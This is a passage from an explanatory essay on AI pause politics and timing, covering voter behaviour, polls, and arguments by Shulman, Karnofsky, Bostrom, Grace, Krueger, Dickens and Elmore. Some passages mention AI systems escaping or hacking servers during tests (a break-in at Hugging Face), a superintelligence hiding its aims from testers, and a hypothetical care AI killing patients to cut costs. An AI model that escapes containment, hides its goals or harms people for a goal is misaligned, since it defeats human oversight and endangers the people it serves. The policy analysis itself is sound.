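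Healy and Malhotra then looked for the reason. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term, so the problem wasn't that a successor got the credit. Voters didn't favour spending just before an election either. Relief won votes only when it went to individuals, such as farmers compensated for lost crops, and not when it went to whole communities, for example to clear debris. This is a bad sign for a pause in AI development, which would not give money to individuals.

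Healy and Malhotra relied on vote counts, and didn't ask people what they wanted, when they concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69% put prevention before relief and 20% did the reverse. The survey also described governors who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Extra spending on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. People still put prevention first in 2023, when COVID-19 had faded from the news. In actual ballots between 1990 and 2022, voters also approved 82% of the 11 preparedness measures that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of legislatures' measures in general.

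Both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, but real voters seldom hear about a drainage scheme and can hardly miss relief that arrives while a disaster is on the news. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they couldn't rule out this explanation. Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

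People would certainly hear about a pause in AI, which makes it more like airport security after September 2001 than like a drainage scheme. Healy and Malhotra mention that security as a visible kind of prevention that got plenty of money, but the money followed an attack. If a pause succeeded, there would be no disaster, and voters couldn't tell whether one would have happened without it.

### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

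The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost three AI companies $30 billion and benefit 340 million Americans by $60 billion. Each company stands to lose about $10 billion and has good reason to spend heavily on lobbying. Each American stands to gain less than $200, and will get it whether or not they help to get the rule passed. The rule may well fail even if nobody misjudges the risk and the benefits are twice the costs.

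Americans who want AI regulated look like the scattered group in this example. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. This majority has not led to binding federal rules, but President Trump might oppose such rules even without lobbying, so their absence doesn't show that Olson's mechanism is responsible.

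Olson's argument explains the fight over data centers fairly well. The neighbors are few, the noise and water use affect them directly, and they can complain to a local council. The argument fits extinction less well, because everyone has a large stake in staying alive. Only the part about free-riding still applies. Even a person who cares deeply about the outcome can reasonably think that one more letter to Congress won't change it, and so not write one.

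Scattered interests sometimes win, as they have in environmental regulation. Companies also do not always oppose rules. A company that would like to go slower but fears losing to its rivals has a reason to want a law that binds every company.

### The issue-attention cycle

The political economist Anthony Downs thought that public interest in a problem mostly follows its own course, whatever happens to the problem. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) asked how long Americans' sudden interest in the environment would last. He described five stages of public interest, and the first three match the early history of AI risk quite closely.

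In the pre-problem stage, experts are alarmed and the public hardly notices. AI risk was roughly at this stage until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", some event makes the problem obvious, and people are confident that society can fix it soon. For AI, this stage included the open letter, the jump in concern, President Biden's order and the British summit, all within about eight months in 2023. In the third stage, people realise how much they would have to give up to solve the problem, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes it. Slowing AI down would mean sacrificing better products and growth, and perhaps a lead over China.

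In the fourth stage, people gradually lose interest, as some get discouraged, others avoid a frightening subject and others get bored. In the last, the post-problem stage, a newer issue takes over and interest returns only in short bursts. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs, explains that attention seldom stays on one issue long enough to build the pressure that effective change needs. For example, Healy and Malhotra cite a late-2006 poll in which 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded it. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The true fall was probably smaller, since the first figure includes second choices, but it was still large.

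Whether AI went through the fourth stage between 2023 and 2025 depends on the poll. YouGov and Gallup found people growing less worried for much of that time, while Pew found no real change. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, found that worry about AI's effects had been increasing since the organisation's first surveys. These polls measure concern rather than attention, which was Downs's subject, and the British tweets show that attention can collapse while concern stays steady.

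The renewed concern of 2026 doesn't refute Downs either, because he allowed for bursts of interest and set no length for any stage. For the same reason, his cycle describes public attention better than it predicts it. He also expected the institutions and programmes that people create while they are enthusiastic to survive the boredom and stay useful. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which dates from the 2023 summit, is still testing models under a new name. A campaigner who accepts the cycle would therefore use a burst of interest to set up lasting institutions and programmes.

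### Perceived powerlessness

Some people may worry about AI risk but do nothing because they think nothing can be done. There is little survey evidence for this. The closest is a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 US adults, reported by Futurism, in which 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control. But people who agreed might have meant that AI can't be stopped, or that it is dangerous and someone should stop it.

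Other answers suggest that most people don't think government is powerless over AI. Anyone who says the government has done too little about AI presumably thinks it could do more. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute favours regulation, and almost anyone would like the idea of an off switch, but people who thought AI couldn't be controlled would have little reason to ask for one.

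People could still feel powerless as individuals, and this may depend on what they believe others think. Van Valkengoed and colleagues suggest that someone who wrongly believes others see climate change as a distant problem may conclude that acting alone is futile. If the same happens with AI, telling people how many others want caution might do more than telling them again how dangerous AI is. To find out, pollsters would need to ask people whether they think a slowdown is achievable and whether their own efforts would make any difference.

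### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics of AI risk campaigns think the distant danger gets too much attention, which draws attention away from biased decisions, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. If they are right, building support for a pause would mean less help for people whom AI is hurting now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were from the UK and the rest were from the US. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that only the content would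 differ. Participants then rated AI's risks. In the first and third experiments they rated what AI was capable of causing, and in the second and third they separately rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

Reading about extinction raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. The only sign that it distracted people from those harms came in the second experiment, where they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

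This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could rate every risk as high as they liked, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

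Critics also argue that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and helps AI companies avoid scrutiny of their current conduct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of this argument and finds the causal steps doubtful. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and it could have caused the fear of extinction too. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms. The paper accepts that executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but they can do so without mentioning extinction.

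### Whether job loss could carry support for a slowdown

If the two kinds of worry don't compete, campaigners might use the stronger one to build support for acting on the weaker. Job loss is the obvious one to use, since most Americans expect it and many have begun to see it. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but they did not oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. People seem more willing to restrict AI where its effects are already visible.

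However, not all workers are hostile to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports an August 2025 survey in which 57% of workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat, as did 55% of those without a college education.

A bigger difficulty is that people who fear for their jobs may ask for something other than a slowdown. The Argument found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems they fear. Either might be a good policy, but neither would slow frontier AI. A government could satisfy displaced workers with these policies, and if it funded them by taxing AI companies, it would have a reason to want those companies to keep growing.

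Public concern about AI's current harms would turn more easily into support for measures that also address future dangers. A limit on new data centers would please neighbours worried about noise and also restrict the computing power for training stronger systems, provided companies couldn't build elsewhere. Mandatory testing before release could cover both fraud and loss of control. A pause on the most advanced training runs would do much less for a worker whose job existing systems could already do.

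Job losses might also come too late to build support for a slowdown. Companies take time to reorganise around a new technology, so automated AI research could speed up progress before most workers had felt much effect. The voters most likely to demand a slowdown would then do so only after it had become much harder to get one.

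## The case for saving a pause until AI is more dangerous

Because support for slowing AI is so limited, people who want a pause may get only one, and some of them would rather have it late. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose scenarios for advanced AI have influenced many people in the field, argued for a late pause in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Shulman takes the danger of human extinction seriously. He agreed with the one-sentence statement of May 2023 but not with the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. His main question about any pause is what people would do with the time.

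### When a month of delay is worth most

Shulman expects progress to speed up enormously once AI systems can do the work of improving AI. He thinks they will also become powerful enough at that point to threaten human control or upset nuclear deterrence. Developers would then have very little time for their most important safety work, and the systems under development might be trying to hack the servers they ran on. Six months for this work instead of two could make an enormous difference.

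Suppose the dangerous period lasts two months and follows ten years of slower progress. Four extra months would triple the time for safety work in that period, but add only about 3% to the ten years before it. Researchers would also have better systems to study in the dangerous period. Scott Alexander made this point in 2023 in Astral Codex Ten, where he compared a six-month pause at an arbitrary time with a "Surgical Pause", which developers would save until they had advanced models to experiment on.

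But some safety work is too slow to leave until the end. Securing a company's computers against foreign spies can take years, and so can writing and passing a good law. An early pause could help this kind of work more than a late one.

Shulman also expects that clear evidence of spectacular capabilities will create much more political momentum than forecasts do. American polls offer little support for this so far, since general concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026 while the systems improved enormously. But most people saw only better chatbots in those years, and Shulman has something much more dramatic in mind, so the polls don't refute him.

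### Who gains from an early pause

A voluntary pause would appeal most to the companies that worry most about AI. Several heads of leading companies signed the extinction statement, and if only their companies paused, the least worried companies would gain influence. Shulman thinks the same would happen between countries. The United States and its allies lead in making advanced chips, and if only they paused, other countries could catch up more easily. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have made catching up easier still, because it covered the training of large models but not the building of chip factories or data centers.

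A developer can use up its lead only once, which is a reason to save a pause until AI is more dangerous. A company six months ahead could stop for nearly six months while its systems are fairly harmless, or keep its lead and stop when they become dangerous. If it stops early, it will reach the dangerous period with competitors close behind, unable to pause for long without falling behind them. A unilateral pause would help less careful rivals whether it came early or late, so that effect alone isn't a reason to wait.

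It is hard to say how much of its lead the leader would lose by pausing, because rivals who copy its methods would have less to copy, and some might feel less need to hurry. Shulman's argument depends only on rivals closing some of the gap.

He would most like an international deal to control the pace of progress around when AI takes over AI research. The next best outcome would be a race between large groups of countries in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend six or 12 months on safety. He thinks a very close race between companies would be worst, and he fears that an early pause by the careful companies would make the race closer.

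Shulman might make an exception for a pause under a binding international agreement that all the great powers backed, because no major rival could then use the pause to catch up. He also welcomed President Biden's order requiring developers to report on their new models, which let the government watch for danger without giving up the option of a later pause.

### What else political capital could buy

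Even if an early pause did some good, Shulman would put it far down his list of requests to politicians. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, explained the reasoning as a bargain between people who fear extinction and people who don't. For any given level of public support, the worried side should ask for measures that add a lot of safety without annoying the other side much. A six-month moratorium has an unclear safety benefit and would infuriate people who want the benefits of AI quickly.

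Shulman would rather ask for intense work on alignment, and for governments that can supervise AI companies and limit the most disastrous corner-cutting. He also thinks many neglected measures would help against several dangers at once, including AI-assisted coups, bioterrorism and misinformation. People who think extinction is far-fetched could support these measures too.

A pause may lose less goodwill among voters than Wiblin supposes, since about six in ten Americans supported one in April 2023. Companies would object more strongly, but they will be richer and better able to resist when AI is more dangerous. People also disagree about whether campaigning for a pause uses up political capital or builds it. Some reject the case for waiting, including Katja Grace, a researcher who wants to slow AI as soon as possible.

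Shulman argues for saving a pause until a later stage of AI progress, and that stage may be close. On METR's measure, the best models of 2024 had time horizons of under an hour, and by November 2026 the best had reached up to 27 hours. Someone who accepted his reasoning in 2024 could want a pause now without contradicting themselves.

### Karnofsky's worry about a partial pause

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thought in 2023 that the danger might already be close. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would impose a global pause on work to make AI generally more capable, including work on chips and algorithms that contribute to this. The world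 might then alternate between small advances and further pauses for decades. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Two of his reasons count against waiting. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, so they didn't need to wait for better ones. He also thought it was hard to rule out that a modestly larger model would be catastrophically dangerous.

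Karnofsky hesitated because he expected that campaigning for a full pause might produce only a partial one, which could take several forms:

- Some countries might pause while others didn't, and many researchers would move.
- Governments might ban large training runs but allow better algorithms and more chips. Progress could then be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended, perhaps because people had decided that the campaigners were crying wolf.
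- Rules with many loopholes might bind only people who chose to obey their spirit. The most worried people would stop working on AI, and the least worried would race ahead.
- Governments might pass no rules, or rules aimed at the wrong thing, and the most worried people might leave the field anyway.

He didn't think every partial pause would be bad. He thought it would probably be good if Congress, with broad public support, stopped training runs above the current level until scientists could convincingly limit the risks. He thought so even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined, because the law would show the world how seriously the US took the threat. A patchily enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel seemed worse to him than nothing. He had little confidence in either judgement.

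Shulman has more reason to dislike the first of these, because it would be a unilateral pause. He and Karnofsky differ over whether an American pause would mainly persuade other countries or mainly let them catch up, and neither cites evidence that would settle it. Karnofsky thought at least someone should campaign for a pause, partly to find out how far the public would go. He put most of his own effort into getting companies to commit to pausing under stated conditions.

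### Bostrom's surgery analogy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), presents a mathematical model of when to build superintelligence. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, which may kill the patient but is the only alternative to dying of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, an approach that philosophers call person-affecting.

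In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. The average person alive today has about 40 years left without it. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when x is below about 97%.

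This threshold depends heavily on how long people would live with superintelligence. If they had 60 years left with it and 40 without it, the threshold would be about 33%. Even if they had 1,400 years left with it, accepting a 97% risk would make no sense if waiting a few years could make the launch much safer.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but each year some people die who would have benefited from an earlier launch. An example that leaves out most of Bostrom's details makes it easier to see how these two effects balance.

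Let m be the rate at which people die each year before the launch. Let P₀ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety work reduces this probability at a steady rate k. If the launch happens after t years, a person alive today has this chance of living to see it and surviving it:

e⁻ᵐᵗ × (1 − P₀e⁻ᵏᵗ)

The first factor is the chance of still being alive after t years, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Setting the derivative to zero shows that their product is largest when the remaining risk, P₀e⁻ᵏᵗ, has fallen to m/(m + k). Until then, another month of safety work saves more lives than are lost to ordinary deaths during that month, and after that it saves fewer.

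With m = 0.025, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, k = 0.2 and P₀ = 0.5, the best launch risk is 0.025/0.225, or about 11%. The risk takes about 7.5 years to fall that far. A person's chance of a good outcome is then about 74%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. If better medicine halved the ordinary death rate, each year of waiting would carry less risk of death, so the best launch risk would fall to about 6% and the best wait would grow to nearly 11 years.

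The starting risk doesn't appear in m/(m + k), so it affects only how long to wait. Someone who thinks the risk is 90% today should wait until it falls to 11%, and so should someone who thinks it is 50%. Someone who thinks it is already below 11% should launch immediately.

Bostrom counts years of life instead of the chance of a good outcome, but his basic model gives similar results. A fuller version gives less weight to years in the distant future, assumes that life with superintelligence would be twice as good, and treats each extra year as worth a little less than the one before. These are the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%:

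| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Best wait, basic model | Best wait, fuller model | Risk at launch, fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

In the simplified example, safety work reduces the risk by about 18% a year, so its wait of 7.5 years and launch risk of 11% fall between the second and third rows. The longest waits in the table come with moderate progress, because fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, while very slow progress reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. With progress of 1% a year, the best choice in either version is to launch with a close to 50% chance of killing everyone. Many people would take this result as a reason to reject the assumptions it follows from.

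### A burst of safety progress at the end

Nothing in the model so far favours pausing late, because safety work is equally effective throughout. Bostrom changes this by dividing time into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). He doesn't define AGI precisely, but the term usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Phase 2 is any further delay before developers deploy it on a large scale.

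During Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which of their results will carry over. In Phase 2 they have the real system and can test it in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

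In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. When AGI arrives, the annual reduction rises to 70% for about four months, then falls to 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. The first 16 months after AGI arrives therefore cut the risk by nearly half, while the five years before it cut the risk by less than a quarter.

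The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk started at 20%, and 1.3 years if it started at 50%. If someone could also shorten Phase 1, the best plan for a starting risk of 50% would be to build AGI immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He goes further than Shulman, who opposed an early pause but didn't call for faster progress.

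But the size of the burst is an assumption. Bostrom chose the 70% and 25% figures to illustrate a plausible scenario, and nobody can measure how much safer researchers could make a system that doesn't exist yet. His model shows what follows if safety work goes much faster near the end. He and Shulman both believe it will, but the model is not evidence for that belief.

Bostrom also assumes that the AGI itself can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. In one version he doubles the ordinary death rate during Phase 2 to allow for wars or new weapons, which shortens the best pause, but he doesn't include the possibility that the system escapes while researchers are studying it. This is a serious omission, because OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the system is dangerous to keep, developers may need to pause before they build it.

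### Future generations and consent

Extinction would prevent all future generations from being born, and Bostrom's model gives this no weight. Giving it even a little weight could change the answer. In the simplified example, waiting 15 years instead of 7.5 reduces a living person's chance of a good outcome from 74% to 67% but cuts the risk of extinction from 11% to 2.5%. Many people would accept that trade for the sake of their descendants.

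For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) approaches timing this way, weighing the danger of superintelligence against the protection it could give from threats such as bioweapons. Suppose, as an illustration, that other dangers have a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. If this rate replaces the ordinary death rate in the simplified example, the best time to launch is after 23 years, when the launch risk is about 0.5%. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, in theory, even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely.

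The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the focus on living people very unlike Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade others to care about the far future. Häggström accepts that Bostrom states this restriction openly, but complains that Bostrom can argue for rushing ahead and then, if anyone objects, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström dreads policymakers taking Bostrom's paper literally, and worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to go faster.

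Häggström also doubts that living people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll favored caution, which is consistent with his view.

Surgeons also need their patients' consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he might find too strict. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

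Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world to go on, and that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still find an analysis of the risks useful. In reply to the point about children, he noted that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry.

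Bostrom added that he would defend the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, not as correct by itself. He also argued that governments act more as if they served living citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but as another commenter replied, a government can care less about future people than about its own voters and still think extinction uniquely bad. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely as an argument for speed, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

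### Being able to stop at the right moment

The calculations also assume a single planner who chooses the launch date for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has this power and that people's interests differ. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, who can wait. He also lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could misfire. For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

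Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause by using some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a few months. If the risk is high, the best pause in his two-phase model lasts more than a year, so the leader couldn't complete it unless its rivals stopped too.

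The developer would also need to know when to stop. In another version of the model, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and has to learn from tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it usually passes. Developers can use these tests to identify a very dangerous system, but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

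Häggström says that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intelligence or its aims. He is replying to Amodei, who has said that everyone in Washington would know if AI reached the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Shulman's political argument has a similar weakness. He expects governments to act once the evidence is clear, but he also thinks developers might then have as little as two months for crucial safety work. Governments would have about the same time to agree on what to stop and how to check that others had stopped. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centers were idle. Two rival governments would probably need much longer than two months to agree on such inspections, so even people who want to delay a pause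 have a reason to start negotiating early.

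## The case for slowing down as soon as possible

Others want governments to go beyond early negotiations and slow AI development as soon as they can. Much of their reasoning comes from Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. In December 2022, three months before the open letter, people who feared extinction from AI mostly worked on making it safe and rarely discussed slowing it down. Grace (2022) found this strange in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, because these people were prepared to design a flawless superintelligence but thought it hopeless to talk others out of building a dangerous one.

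Many of them assumed that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace answered with a list of technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries have also largely refrained from genetically modifying people, without any agreement between them. The list shows that restraint is possible, though few of these technologies had the backing of companies as rich as today's AI developers.

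Grace also thought that a delay of only a year or two could be worth a lot. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020 when COVID-19 was spreading. But she only tentatively favoured slowing AI soon. She mentioned the argument that people with a limited "slowing budget" should spend it late, and did not settle whether it was right. Shulman later made that argument in detail.

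In the summer of 2026, Grace returned to the question of when to slow AI development in a short online post. She listed four reasons people give for waiting: safety researchers will have better AI to help them, only a limited number of pauses are possible, an unnecessary pause could turn the public against AI safety, and the models aren't dangerous yet. She gave four answers, claiming only that they were at least as likely to be true as the reasons for waiting.

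### How long it takes to stop

Grace doubts that governments could stop AI development quickly once they had decided to, as people who would wait for the last safe moment assume. She expects the danger to keep growing while governments work out how to stop. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, lists the stages in *Stop AI Now* (2026): the US government has to decide to stop and open talks with China and perhaps a few other countries, those countries have to agree on a method, and then the rest of the world has to join. One of Grace's readers added that governments often take a couple of years to apply an agreement after signing it.

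AI could change enormously in that time. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double between six and seven times in two years. The best models would go from doing tasks that take a person a few days to doing tasks that take a person more than a year.

Other readers replied that governments can act fast when they are frightened. The US had just imposed controls on Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. One reader guessed that officials could get 80% of the way to a proper pause by telling the big American companies to stop and settling the details afterwards. But the US measures so far restricted the release of models, and a company that can't release a model can still improve it in private.

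So Grace is probably right about a pause that includes China, but less clearly right about an emergency halt in the US alone. Her point also supports preparing early more than it supports stopping early.

### Waiting for proof of danger

Anyone who plans to pause AI development once AI becomes dangerous has to be able to recognise when that happens. Grace thinks that some current models are already somewhat dangerous, and that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are. She expects that, because models improve so fast, it will be very late to start arranging a pause by the time people are confident of the danger.

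Krueger argues that tests may not help much. Testers look for obviously dangerous abilities, such as making bioweapons or hacking, but a system much cleverer than people might do harm in a way nobody had thought to test for. Similarly, a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which moves will beat them. To stop at the last moment, people would have to know where the danger begins, stop before they reach it, and make sure that nobody removes the means of stopping in the meantime. Krueger isn't optimistic about any of these.

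This part of Grace's case holds up best against criticism. The break-in at Hugging Face came within weeks of her post. But because of the same ignorance, no one can show that a pause now would come at a useful time. If AI won't threaten a catastrophe for another 20 years, stopping today would delay medicines and other benefits for little gain in safety.

The campaign group PauseAI has called for a halt since 2023. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* cites a rule from Stuart Russell that people facing an uncertain deadline should do whatever would be best if the deadline were the earliest possible one. That is sensible when acting early has few downsides. The rule is harder to defend for a halt with large downsides, because it gives no weight to the chance that the deadline is much later.

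### Whether one pause makes another easier

Grace thinks a pause now would make a later one much more likely, rather than using up the chance of one, because many people would support a pause if they thought it was possible. A first pause would also leave behind laws, inspectors and people with experience. She argues that if pausing is the most important thing governments will ever have to do, they shouldn't be trying it for the first time when it matters.

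Several readers were unconvinced. One put the odds at about 50-50 that an early pause would make a later one more likely. If the risk was low at the time, companies could point out, probably correctly, that the pause had done little for safety, and politicians might remember that when asked for another. Another reader brought up COVID-19 lockdowns. Governments now have practice at imposing them, but so many people came to resent them that a second round might be harder to impose.

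Grace's defenders answered that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people would hardly notice a halt to AI research. This seems right as long as existing products stay available. It might not hold if many people had their savings in AI companies, whose shares would presumably fall. The worry about stopping too early also had more force in 2023, when AI was much weaker.

Grace's claim about machinery is more secure than her claim about political support, because a treaty and trained inspectors would be useful in a later pause even if the first had been unpopular. Both the claim about political support and its opposite are guesses.

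### A public that feels powerless

Grace also expects a successful pause to change how people feel about their own influence. She thinks the public largely hates AI but does nothing because it believes technological progress is unstoppable. If people saw institutions change the course of a technology, more of them would act.

Some campaigners describe their motives this way. In Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who helped disrupt a technology industry dinner in London, says she wants to show others that "they don't have to feel powerless". But activists are unusual, and there is little survey evidence about anyone else.

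The word "hates" is also too strong. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and one of Grace's readers noted that AI apps have topped the download charts for years. Many concerned Americans may do little about AI because they care more about prices or health care, in which case a successful pause wouldn't change much. Of Grace's four answers, this one has the least evidence.

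### Why human-level AI would be harder to stop

People who want to wait often want to pause when AI reaches human level. They expect AI to be safe enough until then, and useful for safety research once it gets there. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) defines human-level AI as a system that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Pausing at any time seems hard to him, but he gives several reasons why it would be harder at human level.

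The most obvious obstacle to a halt is money. AI that can do most jobs would be worth so much that companies would lobby intensely against any halt. Krueger thinks the companies' growing wealth is already making a halt harder every day.

Research would also be easier to hide. An AI system good enough to speed up safety research could also speed up work on more powerful AI, probably by more. Models tend to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to measure, and gains in capability are much easier to measure than gains in safety. If one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would have trouble finding the work.

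This is a problem for PauseAI, which wants to enforce a pause by tracking chip sales and looking for the huge buildings that house the chips and use a lot of power. PauseAI thinks that groups other than governments couldn't secretly gather enough chips to build AGI until at least a decade after the big companies could. AI that invented much more efficient training methods might shorten that gap considerably.

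Dickens also distrusts the judgement of companies that plan to use their lead to slow down at the last minute. A company that stops will certainly lose profits, and a rival may cause a catastrophe anyway, while a company that continues only risks causing one. He can't imagine executives weighing these options rationally when they are under so much pressure to believe that continuing is safe. And he thinks AI that could replace most workers would change society so much that nobody should rely on a plan made beforehand.

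Dickens acknowledges that if AI starts taking people's jobs, the public will dislike it much more, and the resulting political will might outweigh the extra money on the other side. He hopes it does, though he doesn't see this as a reason to put off trying. His hope depends on displaced workers asking for a pause, but polls suggest many would instead ask for a guaranteed job or income. Even overwhelming public support wouldn't help inspectors find a hidden project, so the difficulty of finding one remains an objection to waiting.

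Slowing down as soon as possible and slowing down at human level may turn out to happen at about the same time. Dickens notes that AI might already be at human level by the time politicians have agreed to a pause and written the rules.

### Campaigning before the incident

Holly Elmore left her job in another field after seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, and founded PauseAI US a few months later. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, criticises people who count on a warning incident to win the argument for them. She thinks an incident spurs people to act only if it gives them evidence that they already know would confirm the danger, they recognise it quickly, and they see what to do next.

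To show how easily an incident could fail to raise public concern, she imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time, and staff would blame power cuts or faulty updates. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some people might be arguing about end-of-life care instead. Campaigners therefore have to explain the danger and the remedy in advance, just as they would if no incident were coming.

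For similar reasons, Elmore thinks it is futile to look for the right moment to ask for a pause. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that the risk was already too high and too close for better forecasts to matter much. When a reader raised Shulman's argument for waiting, she replied that trying to time a pause was too clever, and that campaigners gain political capital by talking about a pause rather than using it up. PauseAI argues, more practically, that getting from the first protests to a treaty in force could take many years, while more money goes into lobbying against it.

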